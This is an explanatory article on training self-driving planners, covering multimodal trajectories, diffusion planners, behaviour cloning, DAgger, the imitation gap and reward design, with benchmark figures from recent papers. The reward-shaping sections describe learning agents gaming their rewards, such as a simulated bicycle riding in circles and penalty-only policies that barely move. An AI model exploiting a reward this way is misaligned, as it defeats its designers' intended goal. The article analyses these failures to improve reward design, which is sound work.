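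This problem partly averages out over many recordings. If drivers pass on the left and right equally often, the targets average about 45 per cent for each safe pass and 10 per cent for the collision, and the network picks a safe pass. Sun and colleagues also apply an initial filter to the candidates, then use a rule-based program to grade the remaining ones on safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. They train the network to predict those grades. The program can mark the right-hand pass as safe even when the recorded driver went left.

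The size of the list matters. Sun and colleagues retrained an earlier planner of this type, Hydra-MDP, with lists of different lengths and scored each result with EPDMS, an extension of PDMS that checks more rules. EPDMS runs from 0 to 1, but they report it out of 100.

| Trajectories in the list | EPDMS | Training memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 85.02 | 9.5 GB |
| 4,096 | 86.33 | 15.5 GB |
| 16,384 | 87.35 | 38.9 GB |

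A list of 32,768 trajectories did not fit in the graphics processor's 48 GB of memory. *SparseDriveV2* instead stores 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles separately and combines them into 262,144 trajectories. It can then pair the same path round the van with a prompt start or a long wait.

A list of 1,024 entries is probably long enough to include going left, going right and stopping, so longer lists are likely to help mostly by adding finer adjustments, such as a slightly wider pass. Lengthening the list can't by itself add a manoeuvre that is missing from the recordings. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) describes this limited coverage as a fundamental weakness of fixed vocabularies.

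### Generating trajectories from noise

Diffusion planners generate trajectories instead of choosing them from a list. Training adds random noise to the logged trajectory and teaches the network to remove it. To plan, the network starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Different starting noise can lead to different trajectories, so in principle the planner can represent paths on both sides of the box.

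Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DIVER* that training on one logged trajectory per scene leaves no variety, because the best-fitting distribution puts all its probability on that trajectory. This holds exactly if the network can tell every training scene apart. If the network treats similar scenes alike, the best-fitting distribution contains both passes, as the mixture did, so collapse onto one trajectory is not mathematically inevitable.

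This does seem to happen in practice. In *DiffusionDriveV2*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three diffusion planners generate 20 trajectories for each NAVSIM test scene. They measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of trajectories, relative to how far the trajectories reach from the car. They also scored the top-ranked trajectories before any selector chose between them.

| Planner | Diversity | PDMS, top 1 | PDMS, top 5 | PDMS, top 10 |
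|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 0.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 42.3 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 75.3 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 30.3 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 84.4 |

Plain diffusion produces almost the same trajectory in all 20 samples. DiffusionDrive avoids this by starting from anchors, which are typical trajectories for manoeuvres such as turning and overtaking. The result is again a mixture, with one bell curve around each adjusted anchor. But training adjusts only the anchor nearest to the logged trajectory. If the driver went straight, the overtaking trajectory gets no correction for that scene, even if it runs into another car. This explains how one planner can have excellent top candidates but a poor top ten. DiffusionDriveV2 adds a reward that also penalises collisions in trajectories from the other anchors, and gives up some diversity for better quality.

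A planner that generates varied trajectories may still pick nearly the same one every time. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) measured an average distance of 0.571 between DiffusionDrive's candidates but only 0.037 between the trajectories it selected, and treats the difference as a failure. The car can carry out only one plan, so a consistent choice is acceptable unless it is wrong or later training by trial and error depends on the planner trying different things.

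### Choosing between the answers

Mixtures, vocabularies and diffusion planners can all represent several answers, but the recordings don't show which ones are acceptable. The weights in a mixture estimate how often drivers did each thing. If 80 per cent of drivers pass the van with half a metre to spare and 20 per cent leave a full metre, the closer pass gets the larger weight, although the wider one would be safer for the delivery driver. But a rare response isn't necessarily better, since it may be a mistake.

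Good candidate trajectories are now easier to produce than to recognise. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), Rao, Tang and colleagues had a planner called DriveSTA propose 64 trajectories for each NAVSIM test scene. The best of the 64 averaged 99.75 PDMS, so by the benchmark's own rules a nearly perfect plan was almost always available. The trajectory that the planner's scorer picked averaged only 94.76.

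Rao and colleagues also estimated the outcomes of trajectories that were not recorded. For each training scene, they bent the logged trajectory smoothly to either side, stretched or shortened it to change the speed, and simulated thousands of these variants among the logged traffic. Of the variants they kept for training the scorer, about 49 per cent had a perfect score and 34 per cent scored zero, so a small change to a good trajectory often does no harm but is also often disastrous.

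They then looked for alternatives that scored at least 95, passed every safety and comfort check, and differed from one another by at least 0.25 m on average. They found about 27 per scene in 95,998 scenes, and none in another 7,265. In 55 per cent of the scenes with alternatives, at least one scored higher than the human driver. With the scoring losses kept the same, training different proposals towards different alternatives raised the selected plan's score from 93.78 to 94.42.

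Variants need to differ by only 0.25 m, so many of the 27 may be small variations on one manoeuvre rather than separate decisions. Because every variant starts from the log, the search can miss quite different responses. The logged cars also don't react to the new plan, so a variant that pulls out in front of one may look worse or better than it would be on the road.

Trajectories that score higher than the human's mostly do so by travelling further along the road. Almost every human trajectory that scored below 95 lost its points on progress alone, and the driver may have had a good reason to go slowly. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 503 pairs from NAVSIM in which a slow human trajectory and a faster alternative differed only in their progress score. A single annotator, who was also an author of the paper, preferred the human trajectory in 60.4 per cent of them. The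 exact figure is therefore uncertain, but it suggests that neither the recording nor the higher progress score reliably identifies the better drive.

Kirby and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they invented extra labels. They took a longer stretch of the human's driving, compressed it into the normal planning time and used this faster trajectory as a second target. The score on NAVSIM's original test rose from 90.0 to 90.6, but it fell from 39.4 to 37.8 on a set of seven harder scenes, where the car starts slightly out of position and needs to be more cautious. A drop on so few scenes is weak evidence, but a faster trajectory could plausibly be acceptable in some scenes and wrong in others.

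### Why drivers differ

Before using varied recordings as labels, an engineer needs to know why they vary. Two drivers may have made equally good choices, they may have been heading to different destinations, or one may have made a mistake. The recorded positions can look the same in all three cases, but each case needs a different label.

| Cause of the difference | Example | What to do with the recordings | Information that would help |
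|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good choices | One driver passes the box on the left, another on the right | Keep both as acceptable answers | Several drivers with the same instructions in the same scene, and people's judgement of each response |
| A different goal or route | One driver moves left for a turn, another carries straight on | Keep both, but give the network the goal | The route by lane, the destination and any request from the passenger |
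| Driver error | One driver pulls out and makes an oncoming car brake hard | Remove the recording or label it as a mistake | What happened next, the traffic rules and the opinion of independent reviewers |

Missing goals are the easiest of these to deal with mathematically. If g is the driver's goal, the spread of the recorded actions splits into two parts:

Var(A) = Var(E[A | g]) + E[Var(A | g)].

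Drivers' positions vary partly because drivers have different goals and partly because drivers with the same goal still differ. Suppose half the drivers have moved into a lane 3.5 m to the left to make a turn and half have stayed in their lane, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 m within each lane. A car following the mean trajectory would straddle the lane line. The total variance is 1.75² + 0.2² = 3.10 square metres, and giving the network information about which drivers are turning reduces it to 0.04.

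Public datasets give only part of this information. In *WOD-E2E*, the network receives one of three commands (go straight, go left or go right), which Waymo derives from the car's route over the next ten seconds. Xu and colleagues state that the commands leave out lane changes, small moves around objects and speed. A driver who changes lanes for a turn 15 seconds away may therefore have the same command as one going straight. A taxi driver who slows down to look for a passenger could also look overcautious.

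The causes of differences in speed can be hard to separate. *MeanFuser* (2026) presents a planner that draws its starting noise from several bell curves. In one scene, the planned speed rose from 3.45 to 9.11 m/s as the centre of the chosen curve increased, which the paper describes as a shift from conservative to aggressive driving. If several people drove through the scene at speeds across that range, some might be in a hurry, some might have a nervous passenger, and the fastest might be breaking the speed limit. To tell these causes apart, an engineer would need to know the speed limit, the purpose of each trip and the distance to other road users.

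Driver error is hard to identify because breaking a rule is not always a mistake. *DriveCritic* reports that the trained operators who drove the NAVSIM scenes scored 1.00 on the EPDMS component for avoiding collisions, but 0.97 to 0.98 for obeying traffic lights and 0.87 to 0.90 for lane keeping. The traffic-light cases could be real violations or labelling errors, so someone has to watch the video. Many of the lane-keeping cases were sensible. Drivers lose marks for staying more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, which they may well do when giving a stopped vehicle plenty of room. In 663 pairs where the human and an alternative traded lane keeping against progress, the annotator preferred the human in 91.7 per cent. Deleting every recording that broke the lane-keeping rule would therefore remove many examples of careful driving, including some of the best examples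 of how to get past the van.

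## Copying human drivers

When Wayve trained a policy on its 30 hours of recorded human driving without rebalancing the data, the policy learned to drive straight ahead at the average speed, because cars spend so much time on straight roads and in stationary traffic. Wayve then rebalanced the data so that turns and other manoeuvres counted for more.

It is hard to balance turns and straight driving in a training set. For *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) wrote a program that listed the turns available from every starting point in two simulated towns. CARLA's autopilot drove from each point for 30 seconds, and the program kept the recording only if the car had made a turn that was still needed. Straight driving still filled 89 per cent of the quarter-second windows used for training, because the car spent most of each recording approaching or leaving the junction.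 By the end of training, the policy's error on left turns was about 2.6 times its error on straight driving. There is therefore less to learn from the recordings than their total hours suggest.

### How small errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations from an expert's driving, but the policy's own actions lead it into different ones. This difference is called covariate shift. Once the policy has drifted a little, its cameras show a view unlike any in the recordings, so its next output is less reliable.

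Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analysed this in a 2011 paper that also proposed a remedy, DAgger. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step counts as either fine or a mistake. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses wrongly in a situation taken from the expert's driving. After one wrong choice, the car may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it makes a mistake at every remaining step. There are T chances to go wrong, each with probability ε, and each can cost up to T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes beyond the expert's own is therefore at most

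T × ε × T = T²ε.

One minute of driving at ten decisions a second is 600 steps. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the bound is 600² × 0.001 = 360 mistakes. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound.

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", has the policy practise while the expert marks its work:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
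3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

The policy now trains on the situations that its own errors cause. The bound becomes roughly

uTε,

plus a term that does not grow with the length of the drive. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the bound for the same minute is 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 mistakes.

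The comparison between 360 and 0.6 slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. Its ε is the error over the odd situations that the practising policies reached, which may be harder for a network to fit than an expert's tidy driving. The value of u also depends on the road. A small steering error on an empty street is easy to correct, but if the policy pulls out from behind a van into the path of a lorry, even a perfect driver may not be able to prevent the crash. When u is as large as T, the bound is quadratic in T again.

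Both bounds are upper limits rather than forecasts. The quadratic bound covers a car that never recovers from its first error. Even for that car, the expected number of bad steps in the example is about 149, because it makes no error in 55 per cent of drives and may make its first error late in the others. If the car always gets back on course within a second, the expected number is about 6.

The bound can be loose. In Kieto's runs, the policy drove for hours without a collision on simulated roads with no traffic or pedestrians. It made 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent would give a bound of 5.2 million mistakes over an hour, or 72 for every decision. The bound shows only that a low error on recordings does not guarantee good driving. Kieto's runs do not establish how reliable the policy was, since the roads were empty and Kieto did not log route completion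 or infractions.

### Recoveries that good drivers never show

Whether errors compound depends largely on whether the policy can get back on course, and competent drivers give it few examples of doing so. The problem appeared early, in ALVINN, a small neural network built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a van from camera images. Its creator, Dean Pomerleau, found that a person who stays in the lane never shows the network how to return to it. He therefore digitally shifted the images sideways and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. NVIDIA's PilotNet used shifted and rotated views for the same purpose in 2016.

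Plain imitation was not enough for Waymo's ChauffeurNet (2018), even with about 60 days of recorded driving. Waymo's engineers also trained it on altered examples, in which they moved the car's recorded position to one side and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. They added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

Synthetic recoveries work best when the right response is obvious. For example, a program can calculate how to return to the lane centre from half a metre away. But if the car has pulled out too early, the right response depends on how the oncoming driver reacts, which the recording doesn't show.

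In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore stage complete failures in a simulator. Half-trained policies and scripted disturbances cause the failures, while an expert program labels every situation along the way with the action it would have taken. A recording of a crash then includes the action the car should have taken two seconds earlier. The resulting system completed an average of 95 per cent of its test routes in CARLA. It also had an exact overhead view of the scene and a planner that predicted the consequences of its actions, so the figure does not measure the effect of the labels alone.

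Explicit demonstrations of recovery may not always be necessary. Kieto reports that the cloned policy left the road, steered back and carried on, although its training data contained no recovery recordings. Each recording began up to 0.25 m and 3 degrees out of position, and the policy may have generalised from the small corrections that followed. But it also received points along the lane centre, calculated from the car's exact position, so its input always indicated the way back. Kieto proposes an experiment to separate these explanations, but it has not been run.

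### Copying a clue instead of the cause

A policy can closely match recordings of human driving without learning why the driver acted. Suppose that in one minute, or 600 steps, a driver switches between braking and not braking three times. A policy that simply repeats the previous action is right on 597 steps, an error rate of 0.5 per cent. But it never starts braking by itself, because on the road the previous action is its own rather than a human driver's. A car that starts out cruising will therefore keep cruising, even towards a van in its path.

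This is called the copycat problem. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what caused it. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine illustrated causal confusion in 2019 with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, so the extra information makes it drive worse.

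Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault in the same year while testing the limits of behaviour cloning in CARLA. Some policies stopped and then failed to start again. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. The team also found that training was unstable and that policies generalised poorly among many other road users.

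The problem still affects how researchers train policies. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from a research group that includes Andreas Geiger of the University of Tübingen, describes a training recipe designed around two misleading clues: the car's current speed and the target point, a position further along the route that shows the policy where to go. Following a target point is easier than interpreting an image, and a policy that relies too much on the target point may steer towards it even when it lies off the road.

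KE:SAI's remedy is to withhold each clue until the network can manage without it. In the first stage, the network learns only to recognise roads and objects in images. In the second, engineers add a planner that receives the car's speed but not the target points. The third stage introduces the target points and freezes the image-processing part of the network. Even then, training hides each of the three points 91 per cent of the time, so about three-quarters of the examples (0.91³) have none. With the same amount of computing, this worked better than providing the target points from the start.

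The policy also receives an image from one second earlier, because a single image does not show how other cars are moving. Its planner generates trajectories from noise, which lets it pick one side of a fork instead of averaging the left and right routes. The policy is fairly small, at 68 million parameters, and trained in under a day on eight graphics processors. On six benchmarks, it performed about as well as the best published policies trained only by imitation, using the same parameters for all six. KE:SAI has also released a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones, so other researchers can see which changes did not help.

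### When the driver knows more than the policy

Even a policy that responds to the right causes can fail if it cannot observe them. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an expert recorded in clear weather and a policy driving in fog. The expert sees far ahead and drives fast. The policy should slow down, but none of the recordings shows the expert doing so. The paper calls the difference between what the expert and the policy can see the imitation gap. It causes failure when the best way to drive with the expert's view is not the best way to drive with the policy's.

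A similar problem can arise behind the delivery van if the human driver can lean over and see past it but the camera's view is blocked. Suppose that in 70 per cent of the recordings the road is clear and the driver pulls out, and in the other 30 per cent the driver waits for an oncoming car. The camera images look the same in both cases. A policy that copies this mixture pulls out 70 per cent of the time whether or not a car is coming, so it pulls out in front of one on 21 per cent of all approaches. A policy that always takes the more common action does so on 30 per cent. Only one response was right on each occasion, although the data make both look acceptable. A car with a blocked view should edge out slowly until it can see, but a driver who could already see had no reason to demonstrate that.

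Grislain and colleagues isolated the effect in a simple 13-by-13 maze where the learner could see the goal only when it was nearby. The learner quickly reached the best possible score when it copied an expert with the same limited view. It never reached that score when it copied an expert that always knew where the goal was, because the learner needed to search and that expert went straight to the goal. More demonstrations from that expert would not have helped, since none would contain a search.

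A human driver and a car's sensors pick up different information. The driver may react to a horn that the car has no microphone to detect, while the sensors may cover the driver's blind spot. It is hard to tell from a recording which information the driver used.

The clearest measurement comes from a simulator, where engineers can control what the expert knows. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) starts with a hand-written expert for the CARLA simulator that reads the exact position and speed of every vehicle. The expert brakes for pedestrians that the learner's cameras cannot see, and it passes very close to other cars, which is safe only because it knows exactly how they are moving.

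They made the expert behave more like a driver with the learner's sensors. The new expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and brakes when hazards are near instead of relying on precise predictions of how they will move. At junctions, it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are. They then trained the same network on the same amount of data from the new expert.

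The main test, Longest6 v2, has 36 routes of about 2 km each. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with every infraction. Bench2Drive uses the same score on much shorter routes. The table shows averages over three training runs, with each change added to the previous ones.

| Policy | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
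| Learner trained on the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Learner trained on the restricted expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point enters the network earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, a larger network and more sensors | 62 | 95.2 |
| The restricted expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The original expert also scored 73 on Longest6 v2, so the learner's score rose by more than half without any improvement in the expert's. The gain on Bench2Drive was much smaller, which suggests that the mismatch matters most on long drives, where infractions accumulate.

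The changes to the target points reduced infractions overall, but the learner left the route more often. It had accidentally learned to use these points to find its way back after drifting off the route, and the changes made it rely on them less.

The learner still falls well short of the expert. On routes averaging 12 km in a town absent from its training data, it scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted version of the measure, while the original expert scored 58.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to compounding errors and missing recoveries, though they did not test this. They also leave open whether the same changes would help with human demonstrations, since human drivers cannot be made to forget what they saw.

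### Choosing whose driving to copy

Behaviour cloning gives a bad habit the same weight as a good one. If most drivers roll through a stop sign, rolling through has the lowest loss, and more recordings of the same drivers will not change that. The obvious solution is to copy only good driving, and a company with a large fleet has enough recordings to be selective.

According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla did this by hand. Staff in Buffalo, New York, graded videos from customers' cars, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 driving model on 80,000 hours of curated recordings, which KE:SAI thinks it probably selected from more than a million hours. That would mean keeping less than 8 per cent, although a company may select for unusual scenes as much as for good drivers. Neither account includes a test of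 how much the selection improved the driving.

Selecting which recordings to copy can also remove useful examples. A company that ranks drivers by smoothness will discard recordings with hard braking, but some of those show a good driver avoiding someone else's mistake. The remaining recordings contain even fewer recoveries. Grading each event separately avoids this, but it takes far more work than grading drivers, and the reviewer needs to know what the driver could see.

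There is some evidence that human driving is not the best available example to copy, at least by the rules of current benchmarks. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) trained a policy in simulation with a reward, using real recordings only to set up the scenes. With an added search over possible actions, the policy averaged 93.57 on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, and outscored a replay of the human drivers' trajectories on all three sets of test scenes. However, a higher score does not always mean better driving, as with the slower human drivers in *DriveCritic*.

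### Finding a better teacher

DAgger deals with covariate shift directly, but it needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation the policy reaches, which people find difficult. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is easy to record a person's steering while they drive, but hard for that person to look at sensor data afterwards and supply the correct steering for each moment.

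Asking for labels during the drive has its own problems. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes a person turning the wheel while the policy controls the car. Because the car doesn't respond to their steering, they react late and then over-correct. They also have to label many situations that neither they nor a well-trained policy would ever reach. Another problem on a public road is that people have to let the policy make mistakes before they can label them.

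A safety driver who takes over when necessary gives a more natural signal, but a much rarer one. Spencer and colleagues also learn from the times when the person leaves the policy alone, which suggest that its driving was acceptable. In their driving task, a policy learned to avoid collisions from only about one minute of expert control. In traffic, however, a safety driver who doesn't intervene may have approved of the car's move or may have missed the danger.

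Most researchers who work in simulation replace the person with a privileged expert, a program that reads the exact state of the scene. It can label millions of situations, including those just before a crash. Zhang and colleagues built one called Roach, a neural network that receives a perfect overhead map of roads, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It learned to drive by reinforcement learning in CARLA over 10 million steps, or about 280 hours of driving at ten steps a second. It outperformed CARLA's hand-written autopilot.

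Roach then supervised a policy that had only one camera. For each situation, it supplied a probability distribution over steering and acceleration rather than a single correct action. It also supplied its internal summary of the scene and an estimate of the future return, which indicates how dangerous the situation is. The camera policy completed 78 per cent of the routes in a dense-traffic test in a new town and new weather. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a similar expert could label real drives afterwards, when a computer can use the whole recording to work out where everything was.

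With DAgger, a privileged expert can correct the learner in unfamiliar situations, but it can also give contradictory labels. If the expert can see a car hidden behind a van and the learner can't, the expert will label identical images differently depending on whether the car is there. More practice does not resolve the contradiction. Either the expert's view has to be restricted, as in *LEAD*, or the learner needs better sensors.

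Recent systems have dropped human demonstrations. Rowe and colleagues use DAgger with a teacher trained by self-play, in which many copies of a policy drive among one another. The camera policy controls every car in the simulated scene, and the teacher continues the drive from the state the camera policy has reached, producing a trajectory for it to copy. Wang's teacher can also be given different goals in the same scene, which yields several correct trajectories where a recording has only one.

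*TerraTransfer++* (2026) similarly trains a camera planner from a self-play teacher. The planner scored 95.5 PDMS on NAVSIM's main test, where *LEAD* lists human drivers at 94.5. On the harder version of the test, it scored 59.4 EPDMS, against 57.1 for the largest version of DriveZero. These teachers learned from a reward, so what counts as good driving depends on the choice of reward rather than the choice of driver.

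### Whether more recordings are enough

The simplest reply is that these problems come from too little data. A large enough fleet will eventually record recoveries, unusual obstacles and near misses, and a lower error rate leaves fewer mistakes to compound. Wayve found early support for this in 2019, when safety drivers had to intervene more often after it trained on smaller portions of its 30 hours of data. The correlation was very strong.

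Waymo published much larger experiments in June 2025, using 500,000 hours of driving. As it increased the computing used for training, the loss fell along a power law, as researchers had found in language models. Results in closed-loop tests also improved, which matters more than the lower loss, because that could have come from better copying of past motion alone. Waymo also found that the best network size grew about 1.5 times as fast as the best dataset size, so getting the full benefit of extra recordings requires a larger network.

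This is good evidence that imitation keeps improving with scale, but a power law has diminishing returns. For example, if each doubling of the data removed a fifth of a policy's failures, cutting them to a tenth would take a little over ten doublings, or about 1,300 times as much data. Crashes also remain scarce. At the police-reported rate, half a million hours of ordinary driving would contain about 30.

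More data should reduce compounding errors and add some examples of recoveries, but it does much less to make up for information that the policy never receives. With unlimited recordings of drivers looking past the van, the policy would learn more precisely that they pull out 70 per cent of the time, but it still would not know when to do so. And if most drivers roll through stop signs, a policy trained on more of their driving will still learn to do the same.

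Later results suggest that the choice of data and training method can matter more than the amount of data. KE:SAI's small policy learned from about 1,800 hours of public recordings. It beat both Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim, although Alpamayo 1 had about 44 times as much data. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models also differ in design and KE:SAI trained on some AlpaSim scenes. It still counts against the idea that a policy's quality depends mainly on hours of driving data.

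Geiger made a related argument in a September 2026 lecture. According to the summary in KE:SAI's *Talks*, additional training with a reward in reconstructed dangerous scenes cut collisions by 45 per cent and helped as much as 14 times more recorded data. Another of his lectures that day covered Fail2Drive, a test with 100 pairs of CARLA routes that contrast familiar situations with new ones. Several leading policies did much worse on the new routes because they had memorised how to avoid particular obstacles and did not respond to unfamiliar ones. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, including Geiger, likewise write that imitation handles regular driving well but struggles in new scenarios. Because Geiger is a co-author, this is not an independent opinion.

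The companies with the most experience disagree about what a car needs besides a model that copies human drivers. *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, quotes Waymo as saying that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Waymo combines them with hand-written rules and maps. Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, replies that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations its programmers didn't expect. But Wayve doesn't rely on copying alone either, as its system also maps the unfolding traffic and identifies which paths through it are safe.

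## Writing a reward by hand and testing it

An engineer who doesn't want a policy to inherit drivers' habits can write a reward instead. The reward is usually a weighted sum of quantities that a simulator can measure at every time step.

The reward that came with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is a simple example. Knox and colleagues give it as

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

Here Δd is the distance gained along the route in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement and the opposite lane. A metre of progress adds 1 to the reward, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by only as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

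Recent rewards have the same structure. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up forward distance, speed, a penalty for distance from the lane centre, and a final reward or penalty when the drive ends. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) lists eleven terms and uses nearly all of them to train one of its policies. The coefficients range from 3 for a collision to 0.000025 for each time step, which makes it hard to predict from them how a car will behave behind a delivery van.

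Many of the smaller terms are there to help the policy learn, because a reward for arrival alone is too sparse. Penalties alone are worse, and *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies trained with no positive reward for driving ended up barely moving, because a stationary car avoids the penalties.

### Hints that punish good driving

Reward shaping adds extra reward for behaviour that usually leads to a good outcome. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) lists avoiding pedestrians, staying near the lane centre and not changing lanes too often as possible objectives. A pedestrian's safety matters in itself, but staying near the lane centre matters only because cars there tend to be in a sensible place.

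In some scenes, a hand-written reward penalises good driving. A car that gives a delivery driver an extra metre of room is penalised at every step for being away from the lane centre. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a 2018 racing experiment, the designers noted that their car missed the best line round the track because it always steered towards the middle.

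Such a term can also be badly out of proportion. CIRL, a driving system from 2018, had a reward that subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, and 100 for every tenth of a second in which the car overlapped the opposite lane. Spending four seconds in that lane to pass the van therefore brought a penalty of 4,000, as much as 40 collisions. These penalties are unreasonable even though the policy would not necessarily have hit the van, since a crash also ended the drive and with it the reward for speed.

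Knox and colleagues repeat the advice of two standard textbooks to reward what you want achieved, not how you think the policy should achieve it. They argue that if fuel use and collisions both matter and have the right weights, accepting a worse result on one for a better result on the other can improve the drive overall. Giving up safety for a more central lane position can't improve it, because nobody wanted the lane position for its own sake.

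### Shaping that keeps the ranking of policies

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how an extra reward meant to speed up learning can draw an agent away from the goal. Suppose each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the pair earns 1, and going back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

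The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the policy for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. If the potential in Klassen's example rises by 3 with each step forward, and γ is 1, a step back now costs 4. Going forward and back loses 2, which is what it cost before the designer added anything.

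Over a drive of T steps, with each payment discounted in the usual way, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total is

γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start).

If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, this total is −Φ(start) for every drive from the same starting point. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policies stay the same, as Ng and colleagues proved. They also showed that any other kind of added reward can produce a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

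For a car, the potential could be the share of the route completed. Ignoring discounting, a car that gets halfway has collected 0.5. The potential drops to zero when the drive ends, so a car that crashes halfway loses the 0.5, and a car that arrives loses the full 1 it has collected. The shaping adds up to zero in both cases, so only the original reward distinguishes the two drives. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must also be zero when the training program cuts a drive off at a time limit.

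CARLA's term for the opposite lane almost has this form. It subtracts 2 from the reward when the whole car enters the lane and adds 2 back when it leaves, so the term sums to zero when the car passes the van. CIRL's penalty for every time step is never added back.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly training finds it. Müller and Kudenko tested a learner on a 25-by-25 grid with an ideal potential, the true value of each square. The learner had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps when its initial estimates of its actions' values were all 1 or all −1, but starting them at 0.01 worked well.

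Discounting can also make the hints misleading. Take a 1 km trip at 10 m/s, with ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99. Each step adds 0.001 to Φ, the share of the trip completed, so the added reward is 0.99 × (Φ + 0.001) − Φ, which turns negative after about 100 metres. Standing still scores slightly worse, so the ranking is intact, but the negative rewards may discourage steady progress early in training.

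These difficulties may help explain why potential-based shaping is less common than its guarantee would suggest. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most of the successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler shaping without the guarantee. Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward, so if that reward ranks a crash above staying parked, the shaped reward does too.

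### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward, most of them before any training.

| Check | Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for behaviour instead of outcomes, with no guarantee or good argument that this is harmless? | Fault |
| Order of preference | Does a drive that people agree is worse get a higher return? | Fault |
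| Risk tolerance | Does the reward accept more risk than people would? | Fault |
| Loopholes | Do trained policies show bad behaviour that the reward encourages? | Fault |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | Warning |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | Warning |
| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward to make trained policies perform better? | Warning |
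| Incomplete description | Does the published account omit the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or what ends a drive? | Warning |

A warning means the designer should look further. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car. But the collision penalty also covers injuries, and the repair penalty also covers wear from rough driving, so deleting either would leave one of these unpenalised. The designer has to separate the overlapping part and count it once.

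Knox and colleagues suggest looking for loopholes in a reward by taking a drive with some undesirable behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computing the return for both versions. If the original drive scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

Comparing drives in this way is easier than scoring them, since people often agree on which of two is better even when they can't say by how much. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison into a metric of how closely a reward's rankings match a person's. The paper warns that the metric may mislead designers if people's stated preferences differ from their real ones.

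### An audit of 19 papers

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all published by 2020. They included every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them.

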